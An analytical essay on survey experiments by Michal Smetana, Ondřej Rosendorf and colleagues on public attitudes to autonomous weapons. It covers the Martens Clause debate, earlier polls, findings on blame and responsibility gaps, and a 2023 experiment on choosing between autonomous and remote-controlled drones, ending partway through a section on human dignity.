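# Michal Smetana's survey experiments on public attitudes to autonomous weapons

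## The public conscience argument and the first attempts to measure it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Campaigners call them "killer robots", and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Since 2014, states have discussed at the United Nations whether to restrict or ban them. One argument for a ban is that the public finds it morally unacceptable for a machine to decide whom to kill, and that the law of war gives some weight to the public's conscience. Michal Smetana, a political scientist at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues have tested that argument in three survey experiments, published in 2022, 2023 and 2026. They joined a dispute, begun by two American political scientists, over what a poll on this subject can show.

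The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is a working example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, something between a drone and a missile. A crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there, searching for radar signals. When it detects a signal of the right type, it dives at the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody selects the particular radar or approves the attack on it. The Harpy is designed to attack equipment, although the explosion may also kill the soldiers who run the radar, while campaigners worry most about weapons that would select people as targets.

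A UN expert group settled on a similar definition in September 2026. According to Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari thinks the definition leaves much open, such as which sensors in a large military network count as part of the weapon.

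### From the Martens Clause to a ban

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners turn to the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The modern version is in Article 1(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under it, in cases that no international agreement covers, civilians and combatants "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law" derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

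The clause does not name any weapon or prohibit any outright, but it plainly prevents a state from arguing that a weapon is lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. International lawyers disagree about how much more it does. On a narrow reading, it confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. On a wide reading, humanity and public conscience are standards in their own right, and a weapon that violates them is unlawful even if no custom forbids it. The International Court of Justice invoked the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance.

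The campaigners' case depends on something close to the wide reading. Human Rights Watch (2018), which at the time coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental groups, argues that where no treaty rule specifically applies, the clause creates a legal duty to consider the moral implications of a new technology. Since no treaty rule specifically covers autonomous weapons, it says, states must judge them by both of the clause's moral standards, humanity and public conscience. It argues that the weapons fail the first because a machine has no compassion and cannot grasp the value of the life it ends. Its evidence that they fail the second is the opposition to them. Its leaflet *Heed the Call* (2019) lists scientists, faith leaders, technology companies, nongovernmental groups and ordinary citizens as opponents, and Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign that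 the public understands that these weapons "cross a moral threshold". In the longer report of the same name, it concludes that because the weapons fail both standards, states should ban their development, production and use before anyone fields them.

The demand sometimes takes a milder-sounding form, a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of the Human Rights Watch report, argues in *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (2018) that the difference is only one of wording, because requiring human control effectively prohibits weapons that lack it.

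A survey can help test whether widespread opposition to autonomous weapons shows that they cross a moral threshold, because that inference depends on how many people object and why. It cannot settle the later question of whether the public conscience binds states.

Diplomats have moved slowly. Talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible instrument. More than 70 states already saw its working text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November the convention's review conference met in Geneva and considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), writing from the campaigners'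 side in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and that "elaborate" replaced it in the small hours of the last night. On 21 November the states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations under way by the end of 2026. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaigners' count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

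### The polls behind the argument

Human Rights Watch first invoked the Martens Clause against autonomous weapons in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*. At the time, hardly anyone had asked the public about these weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, added questions to a survey of 1,000 Americans run by the polling firm YouGov. The sample was matched to the population on age, race, education, party and other traits. She asked respondents how they felt about handing lethal targeting decisions to machines, without telling them how well such machines would work, and invited them to explain their answers in their own words. She published the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics.

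About 55% opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% of the sample opposed them strongly. Only 10% strongly favoured them. In a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

The written explanations showed that many of the people who had ticked "not sure" leaned against the weapons until they knew more. One wrote: "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Among supporters, the most common reason was protecting American troops, at least in the half of the answers that Carpenter had coded by then. Yet Carpenter also found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most of all.

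The international figures come from three surveys by the market research company Ipsos. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the later two.

| Survey | Respondents | Opposed | In favour or not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Ipsos, January 2017 | 23 countries | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
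| Ipsos, December 2020 | 28 countries | 62% | 21% | 17% |

Human Rights Watch published the wording of the 2018 question. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. They then read that the weapons would be "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike present-day drones, where humans do both. Finally, Ipsos asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The wording is fairly plain, but respondents saw the word "moral" before answering and were not told whether the weapons would hit the wrong people more or less often than soldiers do.

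Ipsos also asked opponents what concerned them most. In 2018, 66% of them chose the answer that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% that they would be "unaccountable". For 2020, Human Rights Watch reported 66% and 53%, with 42% choosing technical failures. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason. The 66% of opponents who chose the moral objection made up about 40% of everyone surveyed, less than a majority.

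The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said after the 2018 survey that public sentiment was "hardening", but the evidence for a trend is thin. Ipsos had slightly revised the question and added three countries since the previous survey. Among the 23 countries in both surveys, opposition rose in 14, in some of them by less than the margin of error. Overall opposition hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. In 10 of the 28 countries in the 2020 survey, the samples represented a richer and better-connected part of the population. Still, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in all three surveys, a gap that would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

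### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that researchers could learn much about what people would accept in practice from their answers to a question asked without context. In a 2016 article in *Research & Politics*, he asked American respondents a version of Carpenter's question and gave some of them additional information. Some read that the weapons would protect US troops from attack. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

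Without any such information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Opponents had a smaller lead than in Carpenter's survey. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, while Carpenter's sample matched the population. Support rose when respondents read that the weapons would protect troops or do the job better. Horowitz concluded that public opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to claim, based on that opposition, that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause.

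Carpenter answered on Duck of Minerva that the conclusion did not follow. Polling firms advise against giving people leading information before asking for their opinion, and she thought Horowitz had done just that. She wrote that he would have been the first to protest if she had described weapons that ran amok and slaughtered civilians. Her sharper complaint was that his scenarios all concerned possible advantages of the weapons, and none concerned what her own respondents had feared: civilian deaths, malfunctions, and a greater readiness to go to war.

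Carpenter drew a parallel with nuclear weapons. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had found Americans surprisingly willing to approve a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one. She said that they had not measured the effect of civilian casualties, and that a later study by Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein had found it was large. The parallel is weaker than she suggested. As a reader pointed out in a comment on her post, the original study included a version in which the nuclear strike killed 25,000 civilians and the conventional strike killed 100, and 39% of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike.

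Carpenter also cited Horowitz's numbers against him, noting that 50% of his respondents still opposed the weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective. This figure is puzzling because it is higher than the 48% who objected with no information. It presumably comes from a different question, or from a version of the text that persuaded few people. It does support her more modest point that a large group of opponents did not change their minds.

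Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether context shapes attitudes, and it does. Most people have given autonomous weapons little thought, so an answer to a pollster may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls a "non-attitude", produced on the spot. Once the weapons become a political issue, politicians, officers and campaigners will frame them in their own ways, and an experiment can show in advance how much difference the framing makes. As for bias, he had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. It was more informative to test whether people would still oppose the weapons after hearing good things about them. If they had, he would have had strong evidence of a deep moral objection.

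He also pointed out that people who dislike all weapons will tell a pollster that they dislike autonomous ones, so the bare question can't distinguish them from people who object to autonomy itself. Carpenter's 55% and the Ipsos totals therefore mix the two attitudes, and nothing in those surveys can separate them. The open-ended answers she collected help a little, but people are often poor at putting moral reactions into words, as Horowitz noted, and a person who writes that killing is wrong has not said whether it is worse when a machine does it.

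### What counts as conscience

In the comments beneath Horowitz's reply, Carpenter argued that conscience, in the law of war, concerns what people find moral and appropriate, as opposed to expedient. She said that by asking respondents to think only about military advantage, Horowitz had in effect asked them to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

Her distinction is fair, but it does not exactly match the difference between the two kinds of survey. Saving soldiers' lives is in a nation's interest, but it is also a moral reason, and a respondent persuaded by it may still be consulting their conscience. Carpenter herself acknowledged that some supporters believe the weapons would spare civilians, and she called that a moral argument. So information about a weapon can inform a moral judgment or distract from one, depending on what the information is.

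A person might oppose autonomous weapons because they assume a machine will mistake farmers for fighters, then drop their objection when a researcher asks them to suppose that it makes this mistake less often than a human pilot. If the public conscience is a first reaction, polls that record the person's initial answer are roughly the right way to measure it. But if it is a judgment people make after considering the facts, the later answer is the one that counts, and the Ipsos totals include an unknown number of people who would change their minds.

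The second view seems closer to what anyone would want from a conscience that is supposed to guide law, but the facts are in dispute. Nobody knows how often a future weapon will err, and a researcher who stipulates a low error rate adopts one side's premise. The answers then show only what people would think if that premise were true. Carpenter cited work by Sarah Kreps on American polls about drone strikes, which had inflated support by assuming that the strikes were legal and effective.

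Even so, such answers can separate objections that look identical in a poll. A person who thinks that machines should never be allowed to kill has no reason to change their mind when the error rate falls. Two-thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos surveys picked that reason from a list, but Ipsos did not ask whether they would hold to it if the machine were the safer option.

A third possibility is that polls are the wrong tool altogether. Another reader in the exchange suggested that the opinions of writers on international law might be a better guide to the public conscience than any survey. Human Rights Watch has never relied on polls alone, but its campaign cites the views of ordinary citizens as evidence, so it has a stake in what they think.

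### The Prague group and the use of random assignment

Horowitz ended his reply by suggesting that further research test moral and humanitarian frames as well as military ones, use representative samples outside the United States, and compare autonomous weapons with other weapons. Researchers in Prague have since done much of that work. Smetana directs the Peace Research Center Prague and heads the Experimental Lab for International Security Studies at Charles University. He largely studies nuclear and chemical weapons, and often asks whether the public's supposed taboo against them holds when people consider a concrete military situation. That question also applies to autonomous weapons. Smetana wrote all three of his studies on the subject with Ondřej Rosendorf, the first author, and Marek Vranka. Anja Dahlmann joined them for the latest.

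Like Horowitz, they use survey experiments. The researchers write a vignette, a short invented scenario, in two or more versions that differ in one respect. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one version, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, fear of technology and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the text caused it. With 500 people in each group and opinion near an even split, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points.

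An ordinary poll can show that opponents of autonomous weapons also worry about errors, but not whether the worry causes their opposition or they cite it afterwards to justify a dislike they already had. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by changing the error rate described to some respondents but not others.

Random assignment also addresses Horowitz's complaint about bare questions. Suppose one group reads about an airstrike by an autonomous weapon and another reads about the same strike by a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot decides what to hit. The two groups will include about equal numbers of people who dislike all weapons, so these people will lower approval of both strikes by about the same amount. Any remaining difference in approval is the effect of autonomy.

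Randomly assigning 1,000 internet volunteers to groups does not make them representative of the public. It also does not resolve Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios, because the researchers still decide which facts to vary and which to leave out.

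## The 2022 experiment: moral approval and blame

For their first experiment, reported in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), the Prague researchers Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had US citizens read about a military strike that killed civilians. The weapon was more autonomous in some versions of the story than in others. The researchers then measured whether respondents approved of the strike, how ethical they thought it was, and how much they blamed the commanders and operators for the deaths.

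A respondent's three answers may differ. Someone may approve of a strike they find morally dubious because they think the war requires it. Carpenter had complained that Horowitz's questions drew out this kind of practical judgment, and asking separately about ethics partly addresses her complaint. Blame concerns people rather than the act, so a respondent can think a strike was wrong without thinking that anyone in particular was at fault.

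As the weapon's autonomy rose, respondents approved of the strike less and saw it as less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. Rosendorf and his colleagues concluded that public attitudes to a strike depend "to an extent" on the weapon's autonomy, and that ordinary citizens still see humans as the ultimate "moral agents". They had already reported these results in *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), so their respondents answered before the full-scale war in Ukraine and its heavy news coverage of drones.

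The fall in approval provides causal evidence for the public conscience argument, which the polls could not. Random assignment rules out a general dislike of weapons as the cause, so the fall must come from autonomy itself or from something respondents associate with it.

The result on blame is harder to interpret. "Stayed the same" means only that the researchers detected no change, and an experiment can miss a small one. The result is also surprising given the other two, since respondents thought worse of the strike when the weapon was more autonomous but did not think worse of the people in charge of it. Perhaps they put the extra blame on the machine, or on the politicians who bought it. Or perhaps they thought it wrong to use such a weapon at all, whoever gave the order.

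### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, which he called a responsibility gap. He relied on the old principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. A driver whose wheel comes off is not at fault for the crash if she drove carefully and had the car checked. The users and designers of a learning machine may not be at fault either, because its behaviour changes over time in ways they cannot predict.

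Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. Kneer and Christen (2023) set out his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, then test how ordinary people react to his example. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It acts for reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

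Sparrow then looks for someone to hold responsible. The programmers built a system that learns from experience, so its later choices are beyond their control. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose this target and could not have foreseen the choice. Sparrow thinks blaming either of them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. He argues that the machine cannot be responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow also believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Since he finds nobody who can answer for these deaths, he concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

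Critics have attacked several of these steps, and *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) describes the main replies. One is that programmers and commanders remain legally accountable if they programmed or launched the weapon with disregard for the law of war. Marcus Schulzke adds that armies already share responsibility up the chain of command. Superiors constrain what human soldiers do, and they answer for failing to prevent harm. Other critics accept that a responsibility gap may exist but doubt that a just war requires someone to answer for every death.

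The first two replies work best when somebody has been careless, and Sparrow's example seems to exclude that. But an officer who sends out an armed machine, knowing that its choices are unpredictable, fully controls that decision. If the decision was reckless, the officer is responsible for what follows, and there is no responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument is strongest when using the weapon was reasonable and it did something terrible anyway.

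The 2022 experiment cannot settle whether Sparrow or Schulzke is right, because it measured whom people blame, not whom it is fair to blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading moral theories can assign to anyone and the amount that robust intuitions require. A survey can provide evidence only about the second. Rosendorf and his colleagues found that people hold commanders and operators just as responsible when the weapon is more autonomous. If Schulzke is right, the public is blaming the right people, but if Sparrow is right that these humans deserve less blame, the public is blaming people who do not deserve it, and the finding describes one half of a responsibility gap.

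The finding is evidence against a more practical worry, that commanders could escape public blame by letting a machine choose the target. But the finding may not hold up, because other researchers have found that autonomy changes who gets blamed.

### Blame in other experiments

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into a vignette and analysed the answers of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the vignette, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some respondents read that the pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

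Respondents held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods by 0.89 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely the answers spread. Researchers usually call a difference above 0.8 large. Still, EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall, so respondents did not treat the idea of a responsible machine as absurd. In Japan, the average was too close to the midpoint to tell which side it fell on.

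By contrast, respondents held the general, Smith, 0.65 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods. The effect was similar in all three countries. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference in overall responsibility between the human crew and the mixed one.

Kneer and Christen describe this as partly excusing the humans, which is easy to misread. Respondents blamed the general, Smith, more when the pilot was a robot, although the paper's conclusion reads as if they blamed him less. But they held Smith less responsible for sending the robot than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself. So when a machine replaces the pilot, the human who was blamed most is no longer involved, and the general takes on only part of that blame, while the rest goes to the machine.

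Kneer and Christen think this is a dangerous mistake by the public. They draw on the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people want someone to punish after a harm and may pick the wrong target when no proper one exists. Manufacturers or armies could exploit this by directing blame at the machine.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) challenge the 2022 result more directly in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. They ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public and measured, among other things, how much people blame a drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. This differs from the 2022 result, even though both studies were done in the same country and asked about the operator's blame for the same type of harm.

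The findings may differ partly because the researchers asked about different people. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, its operator has less to do, so it makes sense to blame the operator less. The commander's decision to use the weapon becomes the main human decision left, so it makes sense to blame the commander more. Zwald and colleagues found that blame fell for operators, while Kneer and Christen found that it rose for a commander. The abstract of the 2022 article gives one result for commanders and operators together, and a combined measure could easily stay flat if blame for the two moved in opposite directions. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, the average for the pilot and the general stayed flat for this reason.

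The pattern for commanders is not settled either. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, published in 2022, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person.

The type of wrong also matters. In Sparrow's example, attacking the target is a crime, so the obvious culprit is whoever chose it. When a strike kills bystanders, much of the fault may lie in the earlier decision to attack with civilians nearby. A human makes that decision whether or not the weapon then selects its own target, which would explain why blame did not change in the 2022 experiment. It would not explain why Zwald and colleagues found that blame fell, unless describing the deaths as the result of a mistake drew attention to the moment of targeting.

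Kneer and Christen also made it unusually easy to blame the machine. They gave it a name and the power to make its own decisions, and asked about its responsibility before they asked about the general's. Some respondents may have treated it as a character in a story without believing that it could be guilty. To try to keep respondents from confusing causal with moral responsibility, the researchers asked separately who had caused the deaths, and respondents did rate the two differently. But Kneer and Christen say they do not know why people were so willing to hold a machine responsible.

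The wording of the question can matter a great deal, as Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum found in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). In their scenario, a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq, spots a car approaching at speed, driven by a known insurgent and carrying what look like large weapons. The attack kills all four people in the car and five children playing near the road. Respondents read that the drone was either human-operated or autonomous, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that "the drone is to blame for the action".

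Verdiesen and colleagues asked 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, most of them military, and 294 civilians recruited online how much they blamed the drone. The ministry's staff blamed the human-operated drone slightly more than the autonomous one, at 23 points against 15 and 18 for two versions of the latter, while the civilians blamed it much less, at 29 points against about 50. Perhaps people who work in a military organisation think of a weapon as equipment for which someone is always responsible. But "the drone" is ambiguous when a human is flying it, since some respondents will take it to include the pilot. Neither sample was representative, and the researchers warn against comparing the two directly. Because they did not ask about blame for the humans involved, their figures neither support nor contradict the finding that blame of commanders and operators is constant.

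Their other questions are a more useful check on the 2022 experiment. Both groups supported the military use of human-operated drones more than that of autonomous ones, which fits the fall in approval. The fall in perceived ethicality has less support. Both groups thought the two kinds of drone had acted equally fairly, and Kneer and Christen's respondents thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or a machine had done it. But bombing soldiers who have surrendered is so plainly wrong that who or what did it could hardly make it worse, and fairness is a poor measure for judging an attack that kills five children. People are more likely to disagree about an ordinary strike with civilian casualties, so the 2022 experiment was better able to detect a moral difference.

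Blaming someone less is also different from finding it hard to say whom to blame. In a survey that Rosendorf and his colleagues ran for their 2023 article, 57% of 1,037 Americans said it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for deaths caused by a remote-controlled one, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. These respondents compared the two drones side by side, which makes the problem easy to notice. A respondent who reads about a single strike involving a commander and an operator has two people to blame and no particular reason to wonder whether blaming them is fair.

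### A strike that has already gone wrong

All the scenarios in the 2022 experiment end in civilian deaths, so a difference in outcomes cannot explain any greater disapproval of the more autonomous weapons. But respondents may still infer that some weapons were riskier to use. Someone who reads that an autonomous weapon has killed civilians may conclude that the commander was reckless to use an unreliable machine, and may see the same deaths under a human operator as bad luck. Another respondent may object to any machine deciding whom to kill. Both will rate the strike lower, so their ratings can't be used to separate the two objections.

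Zwald and colleagues offer some evidence against the first explanation. In their experiments, the public's trust in a system's reliability hardly depended on how autonomous it was. But people can trust a system in general and still judge it harshly once it has failed. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* Rosendorf and his colleagues cite psychological research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others showing that people tolerate errors by humans much more readily than errors by machines. If that applies to weapons, at least some of the fall in approval is a reaction to a machine's failure, and the fall might shrink or disappear in a scenario where the strike hits only its intended target.

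Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka put civilian deaths into every version of the experiment, which makes it one-sided in the opposite direction from Horowitz's. An autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a human operator would kill civilians in fewer strikes, but respondents who read about a single fatal strike cannot credit the weapon for the civilian deaths it avoids in others.

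## The 2023 experiment: error, responsibility and dignity

In their second experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked respondents which of two drones a commander should send on an upcoming strike. Most respondents first read how likely each drone was to hit civilians by mistake. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the results, along with those of a follow-up and two supplementary surveys.

The researchers wanted to know how far the public's dislike of autonomous weapons depends on the state of the technology. A contingent objection is one that better technology could remove, such as the fear of errors. The Patriot air-defence system, an existing automated weapon, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. But the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that future machines could be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, because they need not shoot to protect themselves when unsure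 of a target and lack the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgment. If he is right, this objection will eventually no longer apply. A non-contingent objection, such as the belief that no machine should decide to kill a person, applies however accurate the machine becomes.

Whether worries about responsibility can be resolved depends on what people want. If they only want someone to be liable for the deaths, a law can name that person in advance. If they want someone who deserves the blame, and Sparrow is right that nobody does, no change to the law or the technology can help.

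A non-contingent objection can still be outweighed. Someone may think it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, yet accept it when the alternative is more civilian deaths.

### The choice between two drones

Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated task force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, in Nigeria. Intelligence suggested that there was a training camp in a nearby village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Both would keep the UN troops out of danger, but might mistake civilians for insurgents. The autonomous drone therefore lacked the advantage that had raised support for autonomous weapons in Horowitz's experiment, where they protected soldiers better than the alternative.

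Respondents then said which drone they preferred. The researchers made those who answered "neither" pick one anyway, and the main results use this forced choice.

Analysing a choice between two weapons follows earlier research on nuclear weapons, above all *Atomic Aversion*, the 2013 study by Press, Sagan and Valentino. If people regard a weapon as taboo, they should reject it even when it would be useful. Press and his colleagues found that Americans were ready to approve a nuclear strike when it was more effective, and concluded that their aversion to nuclear weapons was weak.

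The Prague researchers tested autonomous weapons in a similar way, but the advantage they offered was a lower risk to civilians instead of greater military success. Carpenter complained on Duck of Minerva that such questions stop people from consulting their consciences. That objection is much weaker here because she herself counted sparing civilians as a moral reason.

The researchers recruited 999 US adults in June 2022 through Prolific, an online survey platform, and randomly assigned them to five groups. The control group read nothing about how the two drones compared. The other four groups read what data from previous operations supposedly showed about the risk of misidentifying targets. One of these four also read that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.

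The researchers kept the stated risks fairly low so that the strike would not seem indiscriminate whichever drone the commander used. They drew partly on figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
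| No comparison (control) | 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | about 13% |
| Equal for both drones, with accountable officers | 189 | about 16% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | about 66% |

The researchers report the 7% figure directly. The other percentages are reconstructed from their reported odds ratios and could be off by about two points because of rounding.

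The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who did not. In the control group, 7% chose it, so the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The ratio of the equal-risk group's odds to the control group's was 2.011, which brings the odds to 0.15, or a share of about 13%. The next ratio, 10.24, brings the odds to 1.55, or a share of about 61%, and the last, 1.241, brings the share to about 66%. Odds ratios can make a change look larger than it is. Here, the tenfold rise in the odds corresponds to a less than fivefold rise in the share.

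### What people assume about errors

The 7% baseline is far below the support found in earlier American surveys, where at least a quarter of respondents were in favour, but the questions differ. Someone who would accept either drone but slightly prefers a human pilot counts as a supporter in a poll and as one of the 93% here. The 93% also includes people who wanted neither drone and picked the remote-controlled one when pressed. The figure therefore shows how widespread the preference for a human is, but not how strong.

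Part of that preference comes from what people assume about errors. The researchers gave the control group's text to 300 other Americans and asked them to guess how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Zwald and colleagues, by contrast, found that trust in a system's reliability hardly depended on its autonomy. People may be more suspicious of autonomy when they compare two drones directly than when they judge a single system.

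People who rated the autonomous drone's accuracy more highly were also more likely to choose it. For each percentage point in its favour, the odds of choosing it were 3.6% higher. At that rate, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the doubling in the main experiment among people told that the risks were equal. This suggests that assumptions about errors matter but explain only a small part of the baseline aversion, since about 87% of that group still chose the human pilot.

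Even that small effect is fragile. It amounts to roughly 12 more people in a group of about 200, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out respondents who had misremembered the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the population. The equal-risk text may also have changed more than how respondents compared the two drones. Its risk figures were probably well below what people guess, so respondents may have learned that both drones were safer than they had thought.

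Respondents' own explanations suggest a much larger role for errors than the experiment does. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." If such worries fully explained the preference, people who were told that the risks were equal should have been close to indifferent, and they were not. Either many of them did not believe the text, or errors were the easiest reason to give for a preference that also had other sources.

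### A small advantage and a large shift

Removing the machine's supposed disadvantage changed the choice of about 6% of people, while giving it a modest advantage changed the choice of nearly half. The forced choice could explain this difference, which would be odd if people simply weighed the risks. When the drones are equally accurate, even a slight preference for a human decides the choice, and nearly everyone seems to have at least a slight one. When the human pilot is more likely to kill civilians, respondents have a serious reason to choose the machine, and for about half of them it outweighs that preference.

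The size of the advantage seems to have mattered much less than its existence. Support was only about five points higher when the remote-controlled drone was much riskier than when it was modestly riskier, a difference that chance could easily produce. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a small fall to a rise of about 14 points. Perhaps most people willing to put civilians' safety first had already switched when the difference in risk was modest. Or perhaps respondents simply chose the drone with the lower number, since they had been told little else that could help them judge which was better.

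The survey of 300 gives some support to the second explanation. If each point of advantage raises the odds by 3.6%, a tenfold rise would require a large advantage, of more than 60 points. Guesses are a noisy measure of respondents' beliefs, so the true link is probably stronger. Still, a difference in risk apparently matters much more to respondents when a researcher states it as fact than when they guess it themselves.

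About a third of respondents chose the human pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians. These respondents are the most likely to object to autonomous weapons however accurate they become. But some of them may have doubted the figures or read carelessly, so a third is a rough estimate of how many people would reject the weapons regardless of accuracy. It also excludes people who object on principle but chose the autonomous weapon to reduce the risk to civilians.

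### Responsibility

The promise that officers would be held accountable had no detectable effect on how many people chose the autonomous drone. About 16% chose it after reading the promise, compared with 13% of those who read only that the risks were equal. Chance would often produce a gap of that size, although the experiment could have missed a real effect of several percentage points. The researchers repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 Americans and again found no detectable difference.

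That larger survey also shows why the result is weak evidence about whether responsibility matters. Most of its respondents thought it harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and reading about the accountable officers did not significantly change this view. Because the text did not ease this worry as intended, the experiment could hardly show what would happen if the worry went away. The text also promised accountability only for unlawful killings, which leaves out the cases where Sparrow's argument is strongest.

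Comparing respondents gives better evidence. Those who thought accountability would be harder with an autonomous drone were no less likely to choose it than those who saw no difference, and the same was true of moral responsibility. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Most people will agree that the problem exists when a researcher raises it, as Ipsos did, but few seem to think of it themselves or choose a drone because of it.

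### Dignity

Campaigners and some lawyers object that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. They argue that a machine treats a person as a data point that matches a pattern, without understanding what it means to take a life. The lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, added that the victim has nobody to appeal to. A soldier can look at an enemy and decide not to fire, but a program follows rules fixed in advance. This objection is non-contingent, because making a machine more accurate would not give it any better understanding of death.

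Critics reply that the concept is vague and that human soldiers often fall short of the standard it sets. A pilot who fires a missile from thousands of miles away may not think much about the worth of the people below. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that it matters to the victims whether a human or a machine kills them. Others accept that something is lost but think that fewer mistaken killings would outweigh the loss.

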